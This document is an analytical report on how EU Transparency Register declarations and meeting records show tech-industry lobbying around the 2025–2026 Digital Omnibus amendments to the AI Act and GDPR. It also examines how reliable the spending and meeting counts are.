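# What the EU Transparency Register and meeting records show about tech lobbying around the Digital Omnibus

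## The Digital Omnibus and the records that lobbying leaves

The Digital Omnibus is a package of two draft laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 19 November 2025. One amends the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The other amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, along with the rules on cookies, data sharing and the reporting of security incidents. The Commission presented the package as a way to cut compliance costs for business and promised savings of €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

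Three weeks before the Digital Omnibus proposal, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the digital industry declares spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying. They took the figure from the Transparency Register, the EU's public database where organisations that lobby its institutions describe themselves, their staff and their spending. They counted meetings using separate records, which officials and politicians publish. How to interpret any of these totals depends on the rules about who files what, and when.

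### The AI half is law, the data half is not

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI inside products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The Commission wanted to delay these duties by up to 16 months and to start them once it had confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026).

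The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, replaced that condition with fixed dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to the Council's *Timeline*. The date for stand-alone systems is the latest that the Commission's plan would have allowed, 16 months after August 2026.

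The law passed quickly. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and reached a deal with Parliament's negotiators on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the old deadline.

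Parliament and the Council also changed the proposal in ways that had little to do with delay. They added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. They restored the requirement that providers register their systems in an EU database even when they consider those systems exempt from the high-risk category. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. Anyone comparing lobbying papers with "the Omnibus" therefore has to specify whether they mean the Commission's text of November 2025 or the law of July 2026.

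The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) officially attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were slow to set up their supervision, which together made compliance heavier than expected. It adds that consultations of stakeholders revealed a need for further changes. Contributions to consultations count as lobbying under the register's rules, so the official explanation overlaps with the one based on lobbying. Governments also demanded simpler rules. According to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement that the EU's diplomatic service republished, the Budapest declaration of November 2024 called for a "simplification revolution", and the Commission has put forward ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence.

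The data half is still a proposal. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It accepted the Commission's proposal that the GDPR should explicitly let developers train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data rather than adopt a new one. Parliament has no position yet. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Cornelißen cites Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) and expects a position in February 2027, after which Parliament, Council and Commission would negotiate the final text. The privacy campaign group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and cookie provisions alone (*Ranking*, 2026). Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, reports in *Digital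 Omnibus* that a split inside the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, led to a pause in Parliament's talks.

### Who has to register, and in order to do what

A joint secretariat of the European Parliament, Council and Commission runs the Transparency Register. The April 2024 version of the register's *Guidelines* defines lobbying, officially called "interest representation", as activity that aims to influence how the EU institutions make or carry out policy and law. This includes meetings and events, replies to consultations, public campaigns, and the drafting of position papers, amendments, surveys and research, wherever the work takes place.

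Several activities fall outside the definition:

- legal advice that helps a client comply with existing law;
- submissions in formal proceedings such as competition cases;
- unplanned encounters and purely private meetings;
- answers to a direct and specific request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise.

Under the last exemption, if an official asks a company for data on its compliance costs, the company's answer does not count as lobbying.

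The secretariat describes registration as voluntary because no general rule obliges lobbyists to register. But each institution reserves certain kinds of access for registered organisations. Commissioners and the members of their private offices, known as cabinets, meet only registered organisations. Parliament requires registration from anyone who wants a long-term entry pass, a speaking slot at a committee hearing or a part in its informal cross-party "intergroups". The Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2022) also lists membership of the Commission's expert groups and meetings with the ambassadors of the country that holds the Council presidency among the activities that require registration. A company that only publishes studies or buys advertisements aimed at lawmakers is lobbying under the register's definition, but it may lawfully remain unregistered. Most large firms want the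 meetings and the passes, so in practice they have little choice but to register.

A corporate group files a single entry, which covers the parent company and its subsidiaries. Joint ventures file their own.

### What registrants declare

Companies and trade associations declare an estimate of their annual spending on EU lobbying. The estimate must include pay for the staff involved, a share of rent and office costs, campaigns and advertising, travel and events, consultants' fees, and part of the fees they pay to trade associations. If an association spends 60% of its time on EU lobbying, each member declares 60% of its fee.

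Registrants report the result as a spending bracket. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* between the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission sets 33 brackets, which widen as the sums grow.

| Declared lobby spend | Width of each bracket |
|---|---|
| Under €10,000 | a single bracket |
| €10,000 to €99,999 | €15,000, €25,000 and €50,000 |
| €100,000 to €999,999 | €100,000 |
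| €1 million to €2,999,999 | €250,000 |
| €3 million to €6,999,999 | €500,000 |
| €7 million to €9,999,999 | €1 million |
| €10 million and over | no upper limit |

The relative uncertainty is largest among small spenders. A registrant in the bracket that starts at €100,000 may have spent almost twice that. At the top, companies that spend €10 million and €20 million report the same bracket. Anyone who adds entries together has to pick a point within each bracket, and the total depends on that choice.

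Many companies also pay consultancies and law firms, known as intermediaries, to lobby for them. The client names each intermediary and gives a bracket for its cost, and the intermediary names each client and gives a bracket for the revenue. The client also includes the fee in its own total. The secretariat openly accepts this double counting, which it considers a safeguard against understating the money involved. Individual entries are unaffected, but adding up the totals of companies, their associations and their consultancies can count the same euro more than once.

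Registrants report their lobbying staff as full-time equivalents. In the secretariat's example, three employees who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying count as 1.75 posts, which is their combined 70 hours divided by a 40-hour week. Registrants must also count unpaid helpers, outside consultants and everyone who holds a Parliament pass. The pass holders' names are added to the register automatically.

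The financial figures in an entry always cover the last financial year for which the organisation has closed its accounts, and registrants have to review their entry only once every 12 months, so the figures lag. A company that confirmed its entry in November 2024 would probably have used its 2023 accounts, and those figures could still be there in October 2025. Registrants should report other changes within three months. If a registrant misses the annual update, the secretariat suspends its entry, then removes it if two more weeks pass without an update.

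### Checks and sanctions

The secretariat screens every new application and can ask registrants at any time to show how they calculated a figure. It does not certify the figures, and registrants remain responsible for their accuracy.

Anyone may file a complaint, with evidence, within a year of the alleged breach. The registrant then has 20 working days to respond. If the complaint is mainly about wrong or outdated information and the registrant corrects it within that time, the secretariat closes the case and the registrant stays on the register. In more serious cases, the secretariat can remove the entry, bar the organisation from registering again for 20 working days to two years, and publish the decision. The European Parliament, Council of the EU and European Commission did not provide for fines. A ban would still hurt a large company because the company would lose its meetings with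 the Commission, but a registrant that misstates its spending and corrects the entry when challenged risks little beyond embarrassment.

### Why some bodies declare no lobbying costs

The 2021 agreement also changed who reports lobbying costs. Registrants now state whether they promote their own or their members' interests, act for clients, or do not represent commercial interests. Those in the non-commercial group give their total budget, their main sources of funding, and the name of any contributor who supplied more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the budget, but they are not asked to estimate their lobbying costs. The agreement took effect in July 2021, and these bodies have declared no lobbying costs since the register switched to the new form that September.

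Charities, campaign groups, universities, think tanks and churches would normally belong in the non-commercial category. A trade association does not, even if it is legally a non-profit, because its members are businesses. An association with mixed membership qualifies only if at least 50% of its members are non-commercial in their main field.

As a result, the register no longer allows a direct comparison of lobbying spending by industry and civil society. An organisation's total budget may pay for litigation, fieldwork or teaching, so comparing it with a company's lobbying costs would greatly overstate what the organisation spends on lobbying. Leaving such organisations out treats their lobbying spending as zero. Think tanks complicate the comparison further because some take corporate donations, which appear in the think tank's own entry only above the two thresholds.

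### Records of meetings

Registrants write their own financial declarations, but the meeting records come from the Commission. Since the end of 2014, it has published the meetings that Commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general (the heads of its departments) hold with lobbyists, and the register copies them into each organisation's entry.

Two decisions tightened the practice from 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081 of 4 December 2024* applies to Commissioners and cabinets, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082 of 4 December 2024* applies to managers, from the secretary-general down to heads of unit. Managers, too, may now meet only registered organisations. Within two weeks of a meeting, both groups must publish its date, place and subject and the names of the official and the organisation. They must also publish minutes with the main points, the positions participants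 expressed and any conclusions.

The old disclosure duty covered about 400 people, and the new one adds about 1,100, according to a count by the Green MEP Daniel Freund, cited in Bion's *von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*. A rise in recorded meetings after January 2025 may therefore reflect wider disclosure as well as more lobbying.

The meeting records are incomplete. Officials below head of unit do not have to publish their meetings. The records list the companies that attended but not the individual lobbyists they sent. The publication rules have the same exemptions as the register, including the one for direct requests for information. Emails and position papers are not recorded because they do not count as meetings.

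According to the European Parliament's *Parliament approves new rules for a common mandatory Transparency Register*, a 2021 press release, committee chairs, rapporteurs (the members who steer a bill through Parliament) and shadow rapporteurs (who follow it for the other political groups) had to publish their meetings at that time. Parliament extended the duty to all its members in 2023. EU rules place no equivalent duty on national governments, although a country may choose to require registration for meetings at its Brussels representation. A company that lobbied a ministry in Berlin or Paris over the Council's position therefore need not appear in any EU meeting record.

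### The two groups and their database

Corporate Europe Observatory is a Brussels research and campaign group that works to expose and challenge corporate influence on EU policy. LobbyControl, based in Cologne, campaigns for stricter lobbying rules in Germany and the EU. Both argue that large technology companies have too much say over European law, and both oppose the Digital Omnibus as deregulation. Their position shapes how they interpret the numbers, but others can check the numbers against public records. As non-governmental organisations, they would normally be in the register's non-commercial category, where entries give a total budget but not lobbying costs.

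They also run LobbyFacts, a database that keeps past versions of register entries. The register's website shows an organisation's current entry, while earlier declarations go to the EU's general data portal. On LobbyFacts, users can follow one company's declared spending, staff and meetings over the years, which makes it practical to compare 2023 with 2025. LobbyFacts takes its spending data from the register, so any mistake in a registrant's entry also appears there.

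## Declared spending: how the €151 million was reached and how far it holds

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the digital industry's declared lobby spending three times. Their total was €97 million in *The Lobby Network* (2021) and €113 million in *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). On 29 October 2025 they published a total of €151 million, up 33.6% from 2023 and 55.6% from 2021 (Stieffatre, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). TechCentral.ie (2025) credits the latest analysis to Politico, but the figures come from the two groups, so the press coverage is not a separate count.

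### How the groups added it up

The groups begin by deciding which registrants belong to the digital industry. LobbyControl's *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow* describes how they did this in 2023. They took their 2021 list, removed smaller companies that had left the register, and repeated the original search to find new registrants. The search added many start-ups in AI, financial technology and digital identification.

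They then take the lower end of each registrant's spending bracket and add up the results. For the bracket below €10,000, they use €5,000 instead of zero. They applied the same rule in 2025, according to the news article *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*.

The €151 million covers many organisations outside Big Tech, including chipmakers and a Spanish telecoms operator. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* lists the ten largest spenders in 2025 as Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, the trade association DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinationals, puts the combined 2025 spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million. This is a little under a quarter of the €151 million, so headlines that attribute the whole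 sum to "Big Tech" are wrong.

The total includes both associations such as DigitalEurope and their members, so it counts some membership fees twice. This makes the total too high, by an amount that can't be calculated from the brackets. The double counting distorts the growth rate only if membership fees have grown at a different rate from other spending.

The largest company budgets changed as follows. Each figure is the lower end of a bracket. The 2023 figures for Microsoft and Amazon are calculated from the increases reported in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025).

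| Company | 2023 study | October 2025 study | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €8 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| Apple | €7 million | €7 million | €8 million |
| Microsoft | €5 million | €7 million | €7 million |
| Amazon | €2.75 million | €7 million | €9 million |

### What the brackets leave open

In October 2025 Microsoft, Apple and Amazon were each in the spending bracket from €7 million to €7,999,999. The groups use the lower end of each bracket, so they count the three companies as €21 million. At the upper end, the total would be just under €24 million, or 14% more. Adding Meta raises the lower total to €31 million, but there is no upper total because Meta's bracket starts at €10 million and has no ceiling. Registrants can choose to declare an exact figure, as the chemical industry association Cefic does with €12.29 million.

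The gap is proportionally wider for small spenders. In 2023, three quarters of the digital companies declared less than €200,000, so most entries have this greater uncertainty, although the large budgets make up much of the total.

Taking the lower end of each range makes €151 million a cautious estimate of what registrants declared. It also distorts changes in individual budgets. An increase from €7.9 million to €8.1 million appears as €1 million, while an increase from €7 million to €7.9 million doesn't appear at all. Apple's budget appears unchanged between 2023 and 2025, but it could have risen or fallen by almost €1 million.

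### Which years the money belongs to, and what inflation does to the series

According to LobbyControl, most of the entries used for the 2023 total covered spending in 2022, and some were one or two years older. If the 2025 study followed the same pattern, companies spent most of the €151 million in 2024. The Commission only announced in early 2025 that the AI Act would be part of an omnibus. The total therefore measures the lobbying capacity the industry had built up by the time work on the Digital Omnibus began, and it cannot show what anyone spent on lobbying over the package itself.

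The time lag also determines which inflation rate to use. EU consumer prices rose by about 12% between 2020 and 2022 and by about 9% between 2022 and 2024. In 2024 prices, the series becomes roughly €118 million, €123 million and €151 million, so real growth was about 4% between the first two studies and 23% between the second and third. Inflation accounts for most of the rise from 2021 to 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory called "a huge increase" in 2023, but for much less of the rise since then.

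### More registrants or bigger budgets

A spending total can grow because the same companies spend more or because more companies are counted. Separating the two requires the number of registrants in 2023, and the sources conflict on it. Both of the groups' 2023 texts give 651. Marinescu, whose account of the 2025 study is the most detailed, gives 565 for 2023 and 733 for 2025, and does not explain the lower 2023 figure.

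The choice matters a good deal. The table below counts the top ten's increase, from €40 million to €49 million, as bigger budgets. For everyone else, it counts each additional registrant at about €141,000, the 2025 average outside the top ten.

| | If there were 651 in 2023 | If there were 565 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average declared spend, 2023 | €174,000 | €200,000 |
| Average declared spend, 2025 | €206,000 | €206,000 |
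| Growth in the average | 19% | 3% |
| Share of the €38 million rise from additional registrants | €12 million | €24 million |
| Share from bigger budgets | €26 million | €14 million |

The count of 651 is the safer baseline, because the groups published it together with the €113 million. The lower count might come from a later revision of the list, but then the €113 million should have changed too. With 651, bigger budgets explain about two thirds of the rise. The true share is probably higher, since new registrants tend to be small and are counted in the table at average spending.

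Some of the additional registrants may not have been new to lobbying. Marinescu attributes the expansion partly to the arrival of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and partly to the transparency rules of December 2024, which barred mid-level Commission managers from meeting unregistered organisations. A company that had been talking to such managers for years without registering would have had to register in 2025, and its existing budget would have appeared as growth in the total.

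Marinescu also describes a concentration of financial power. The largest firms do still dominate, but the top ten's share of the total fell from 35% to 32%, so by this measure the sector's spending became slightly less concentrated. The top ten's combined budget grew by 22.5%, while that of all other registrants grew by about 40%, from €73 million to €102 million.

Staff numbers allow a rough cross-check. The industry's full-time equivalents rose 27%, from 699 to 890, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Declared spending per post therefore rose only from about €162,000 to €170,000, which is less than inflation. So the industry mainly declared more lobbyists, at a similar cost for each. This check is weak because the same registrants supply both numbers.

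### Amazon's correction

Amazon had the largest increase of any company between the 2023 and 2025 studies, about €4.25 million, part of which was a correction. In December 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO complained to the register's secretariat that Amazon had been under-declaring for years. Amazon then raised its entry from €2.75 million to at least €4.5 million in spring 2024 and later to €5 million, as Kroet reports in *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M*. The secretariat also asked Amazon to declare its ties to two think tanks, the Centre for European Policy Studies and the Centre for European Reform. Two consultancies added Amazon to their client lists.

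Amazon told Euronews that it works with trade associations and think tanks and updates its entry "in line with the guidelines". It did not say why the figure had changed.

Amazon's old entry had looked odd next to Apple's because, in 2023, Apple declared more than twice as much spending with slightly fewer full-time equivalents (7.5 against Amazon's 8).

The step from €2.75 million to €5 million accounts for €2.25 million, or just over half of Amazon's increase. Some of that could be real growth, because the spring update may have brought in a new year's accounts. Even if all of it was a correction, it has little effect on the industry total. With Amazon at €5 million, the 2023 total would have been about €115 million, and the rise to 2025 would have been 31% instead of 33.6%. Amazon's declared budget has also kept growing since the correction, reaching €9 million by May 2026.

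### What the secretariat found when it checked

The secretariat's largest documented check began with another complaint. In February 2025 the two groups published *The EU's lobby league table*, a ranking of companies and associations from all sectors that declare at least €1 million. They then reported 28 suspicious entries, some apparently too low and others too high. The secretariat had 17 updated and removed 7, while the other 4 registrants confirmed their figures, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*.

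The groups estimate that the changes were worth €47.7 million, about 95% of which had been over-reported. Reductions came to €23.1 million, removed entries had declared another €22.2 million, and additions came to only €2.45 million.

The companies that had declared too little were better known than the over-reporters, most of which were obscure. Nestlé added €850,000 to its declared spending and the fertiliser maker Yara added €600,000. Oracle, the only large technology company The Brussels Times named, was among several registrants that had mostly under-reported by around €100,000 each. One over-reporter, Charleroi Entreprendre, which supports businesses around the Belgian city of Charleroi, had declared up to €2 million although it held no Parliament passes and had no recorded lobby meetings.

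The secretariat examined only entries that campaigners had picked, so its review does not show that companies generally exaggerate their lobbying. An unknown organisation that claims to spend millions is also easier to spot than a large company that leaves out a third of its budget. The review does show that a few inflated entries can distort a total. In February 2025 the groups suspected 12 registrants of over-reporting, including the FIWARE Foundation, ITTI and Kontomatik, which all work in software or financial technology. Each of these three had declared at least €1 million, as much as 200 start-ups in the lowest bracket would add to the groups' total.

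Implausible entries have been a problem for years. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022) reported hundreds of them. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) discarded 16 of 189 entries above €1 million as implausibly high and identified new cases that looked too low. The European Biogas Association, for example, declared 12 full-time equivalents and €156,000 in payments to outside lobbyists, but a total budget of less than €100,000. That entry had been in the register since at least November 2025.

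### Why the June 2026 figure is €73 million

The 2026 league table's €73 million for the tech sector and the October 2025 study's €151 million cover different groups, so the gap between them does not show a fall in spending. The league table includes only registrants that declare at least €1 million, and 23 from the tech sector did so on 11 May 2026. The October study covers 733 registrants, most of them small. Together, the figures suggest that about two dozen organisations account for roughly half of the industry's declared spending.

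The 23 registrants declared 57.8% more than they had in 2020. This growth rate is biased upward because the groups selected today's big spenders and then looked back at their earlier declarations. A company that declared €2 million in 2020 and €900,000 in 2026 would be left out of the comparison. But the number of tech registrants declaring more than €1 million did not increase over the period, so newcomers do not explain the rise.

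Press reports give different years for these sums. The league table's total for all sectors is €381.75 million. Eydlin's *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026) treat this as spending in 2025, while Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips* says businesses are "set this year" to spend it. Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026) dates the €73 million to 2026.

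The confusion over the year arises because registrants update their entries at different times. When the groups collected the data in May 2026, some registrants had already filed for 2025, while the biogas association's latest budget was for 2024. "Declared as of May 2026" describes the total accurately. If a single year is needed, 2025 is closer than 2026, because hardly any organisation could have closed its 2026 accounts by May.

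### Does tech outspend everyone else?

In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory compared the ten biggest spenders in several sectors. In a statement quoted by The Brussels Times, it said the digital ten spent three times as much as the top ten in pharma, finance and car-making, and twice as much as the top ten in energy. The threefold comparison is ambiguous. Marinescu takes it to mean three times as much as each industry separately. Digital Watch writes in *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* that the ten tech companies "together outspend" the top ten in pharma, finance and automotive, which a reader could easily take to mean all three combined.

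If the claim referred to the three industries combined, their 30 largest spenders would together have declared only about €16 million. The 2026 league table makes that very unlikely. Its 37 finance registrants declared €66.75 million, including €6 million from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe. Even if the other 36 had all declared equal amounts, finance's top ten alone would have declared about €21 million.

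The claim is more plausible when tech is compared with each industry separately, but it depends on which organisations are counted. The tech top ten can have declared at most €60 million in May 2026, because the other 13 tech registrants declared at least €1 million each. That is less than three times finance's €21 million. The October comparison may have left out other industries' trade associations, which are especially important in finance, while the digital top ten includes tech's own trade association, DigitalEurope.

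Tech's lead is narrower when whole sectors are compared. Among registrants above €1 million, tech declared 9% more than finance in 2026, but with 23 registrants against 37, so its average budget was much bigger. Tech's lead is clearest among individual companies, where it has five of the six largest spenders. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports a Financial Times analysis that also found American tech companies spend more than European firms. That analysis used the Transparency Register too, as *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) notes, so it cannot confirm that the declarations are right.

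### What the companies said about the sums

The Brussels Times asked the ten largest digital spenders for comment in October 2025 and quoted replies from two. Amazon said that it engages on issues that matter to its customers and sellers, repeating almost word for word what it had said about its correction a year earlier. DigitalEurope's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said her association had grown because industries such as manufacturing, defence and healthcare were digitalising, and that European chief executives were worried about complex regulation. Neither disputed the amounts, and they had little ground to do so, since the groups had taken the figures from the companies' and associations' own entries and rounded them down.

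## Recorded meetings: who met whom, and about what

Meeting counts are a partly independent check on the spending figures, because officials and members of the European Parliament (MEPs), rather than companies, publish the meeting records. Digital Watch is therefore wrong to write that companies "declared" 146 meetings with the Commission.

### Big Tech's meetings in the first half of 2025

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 146 meetings between Big Tech and the Commission from January to June 2025, and 232 with MEPs. Big Tech here means only five companies. Marinescu gives the breakdown.

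| Company | Meetings with the Commission | Meetings with MEPs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43 | 49 | 92 |
| Meta | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Google | 35 | 47 | 82 |
| Apple | 29 | 47 | 76 |
| Microsoft | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Sum of the five | 170 | 240 | 410 |
| Total the groups reported | 146 | 232 | 378 |

Kroet reports that the groups spoke of "more than one lobby meeting per day" with Commission officials, and MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that they also spoke of three a day. Both rates are right, since the half-year had about 125 working days. The 146 Commission meetings average 1.17 a day, and adding the 232 meetings with MEPs brings the average to three. These rates are for the five companies together, and each company met the Commission on average about once every four working days.

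The company figures add up to 24 more than the Commission total and 8 more than the Parliament total. Joint meetings would explain this, because a meeting that Amazon and Google both attend counts once in the total but once for each company in the breakdown. The gap of 24 could come from 24 meetings that two companies attended, or from as few as six that all five attended. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* reports that Apple's lobbyists "took part in" 29 of the 146 meetings, which fits this explanation. Neither AppleInsider nor Marinescu describes how the groups counted joint meetings, so the explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

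Artificial intelligence came up in 58 of the 146 Commission meetings, or 40%. Data centres and cloud services followed with 23, then the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms' handling of content, with 17. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms, and the planned Digital Fairness Act on manipulative design had 16 each. According to Digital Watch, the companies often discussed the separate industry code of practice on AI, so the 58 meetings on AI were not all about the Digital Omnibus. The count also stops in June, almost five months before the Commission published the Omnibus proposal.

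### What the counts leave out

A 15-minute call and a two-hour discussion each count as one meeting. The counts also don't show whether the company or the official requested the meeting.

Minutes can show some of what was discussed at a meeting. On 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, Amazon met Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. According to the minutes (EDPS, 2026), Amazon wanted changes to the GDPR that would make AI training easier and simplify reporting obligations, and it had concerns about proposals to scale GDPR duties in tiers. The minutes give much more detail than a meeting count, but they only show what Amazon wanted. The supervisor is independent of the Commission and did not write the proposal.

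Parliament's records give less information. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025), an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found that "exchange of views" was among the most common descriptions of a meeting's subject. MEPs have to publish only scheduled meetings, and 88 of them had published none in almost a year. Around half of the meeting records named the organisation in free text instead of linking to its register entry, so anyone counting a company's meetings has to match different spellings of its name.

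This may be why two counts of the same five companies disagree. *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) reports 458 meetings with 206 MEPs in about 16 months from 20 January 2025, or 29 a month. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's figure for the first half of 2025 averages 39 a month. If both counts were right, the companies' meetings with MEPs would have fallen to little more than 20 a month after June 2025, just as the Digital Omnibus was taking shape. Different matching methods seem the more likely explanation.

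The five-company count also excludes meetings held by trade associations such as DigitalEurope. Raphaël Kergueno of Transparency International EU told Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario that companies can use associations and think tanks to present the same positions to the Commission.

### Why earlier years are a poor comparison

The disclosure rules of January 2025 brought many more Commission managers' meetings into the records. Transparency International EU added these meetings to its public lobbying database, Integrity Watch EU, that April (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access*). A count for the first half of 2024 would leave out most managers' meetings, so the 146 meetings alone don't show whether Big Tech was meeting the Commission more often than before.

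Records from the Commissioners' cabinets are better for comparisons over time, because the cabinets have had to publish their meetings for much longer. A Table.Media analysis cited by LobbyControl found that their meetings with companies reached a record in 2025. Companies accounted for 40% of cabinet meetings and business associations for another 29%. NGOs' share fell from 22% under Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission to 16% under her second. Wider disclosure can't easily explain these changes. However, the figures cover every industry, not just tech, and a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer meetings. If the total number of cabinet meetings grew by 37.5%, NGOs would have had as many as before.

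### The September 2025 workshops

The evidence most closely related to the Digital Omnibus comes from five "reality check" workshops that DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department, held in September 2025, two months before the proposal. At the workshops, the Commission asked invited participants how existing digital rules work in practice.

These workshops do not appear in the ordinary meeting records. On 16 October Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, asked under the EU's access-to-documents law who had been invited or had attended, and whom they represented. On 6 November, the day the reply was due, DG Connect extended the deadline to 27 November because it needed to consult other departments. The new deadline was eight days after the planned date of the proposal. Vranken objected that the law allows extensions only in exceptional cases, such as requests for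 very long documents, and that this request was narrow. DG Connect later replied with four attachments.

Of the 138 workshop attendees, 114 (83%) were companies and 9 (6.5%) were civil society organisations, according to LobbyControl. It does not say what the other 15 were. Vranken had asked for the names of the organisations, not for categories, so the campaigners probably sorted them themselves. They do not explain whether trade associations count as companies, or whether an organisation that attended three workshops counts three times. Even if all 15 belonged with civil society, its share would be only 17%, so the imbalance doesn't depend on how those 15 are classified.

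"Companies" is a much wider group than Big Tech, since banks, carmakers and small software firms also have to follow the GDPR. The figures cover only who attended, so organisations other than the nine may have been invited and declined.

### Whom the Commission consults

Business also dominated other consultations on simplification. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, summarises a Corporate Europe Observatory report on 22 reality checks in various policy areas. Seven had only business participants, and eight had no civil society participants. The report also covers the 2025 meetings of the 13 Commissioners involved in simplification. Valdis Dombrovskis, who is in charge of simplification, held 184 meetings, 182 of them with business. Stéphane Séjourné, who is responsible for industry, held 84, all with business.

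| Contacts counted | Business | NGOs or civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet meetings (Table.Media) | 69% | 16% |
| 13 Commissioners' meetings, 2025 | 84% | 7.8% |
| Implementation dialogues | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| 22 reality checks, average | 79% | not given |
| Five digital reality checks | 83% | 6.5% |

All rows except the first come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which opposes the simplification programme. Table.Media's figures point in the same direction but are less extreme. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of Commissioners, since those responsible for the economy and industry would meet many companies in any year.

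The Commission "firmly rejects" the claim that Big Tech shaped the Digital Omnibus. A spokesperson told The Brussels Times (*US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*) that civil society, small and medium-sized companies and academic institutions had "equal opportunity to provide input". That fairly describes the Commission's online call for written comments, which was open to everyone, but not the workshops, where DG Connect chose the participants. It is reasonable to ask companies about compliance costs, because they pay them. But companies are a poor source on how weaker rules would affect the people whose data they use, and nine civil society organisations among 138 attendees could do little to make up for that.

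### Counts since the 2024 election

The Financial Times combined Commission and Parliament records from June 2024 onwards and published its results in October 2026. Andersen reports that Google and its subsidiaries had 302 meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239. Each had more meetings than any European company. The newspaper found errors and gaps in the records, checked the material by hand and calls its figures estimates.

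Google had 22 meetings on the Digital Omnibus, about 7% of its total. The true figure may be higher because many MEPs describe their meetings vaguely. Even so, most of Google's recorded meetings seem to have been about other matters.

Meeting counts can't support Kitson's inference from the analysis that American tech companies have more influence in Brussels than European firms. The environmental group WWF had 431 meetings in the same period, well above Google's total, and Transport & Environment had 410, yet environmental groups have struggled to stop changes to EU climate policy. Who attends the meetings may matter more than how many there are. Transport & Environment says it has become harder to meet members of the centre-right EPP.

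Kitson also reports a separate analysis of Commission meetings by the trade publication Emerce, covering 2025 to September 2026. American firms made up 9% of the companies but had 19% of the meetings. They averaged 5.5 meetings each, compared with 2.4 for European companies. The ratio between these averages falls from more than 2 to 1.6 when American groups that registered a European address, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, are excluded. A few very active firms therefore account for part of American companies' greater access to the Commission.

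### Meta and the right-wing groups in Parliament

Jörgen Warborn, Aura Salla and Pablo Arias Echeverría, the three MEPs whom Big Tech met most often in the first half of 2025, all belonged to the EPP. Campaigners have paid more attention to the groups further to the right. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) reports that Meta met MEPs from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations 38 times between the 2024 election and January 2026, compared with one meeting with a far-right MEP in the whole previous term. In the week of 8 December 2025, Meta met four of these MEPs, and most of the entries mentioned the Digital Omnibus.

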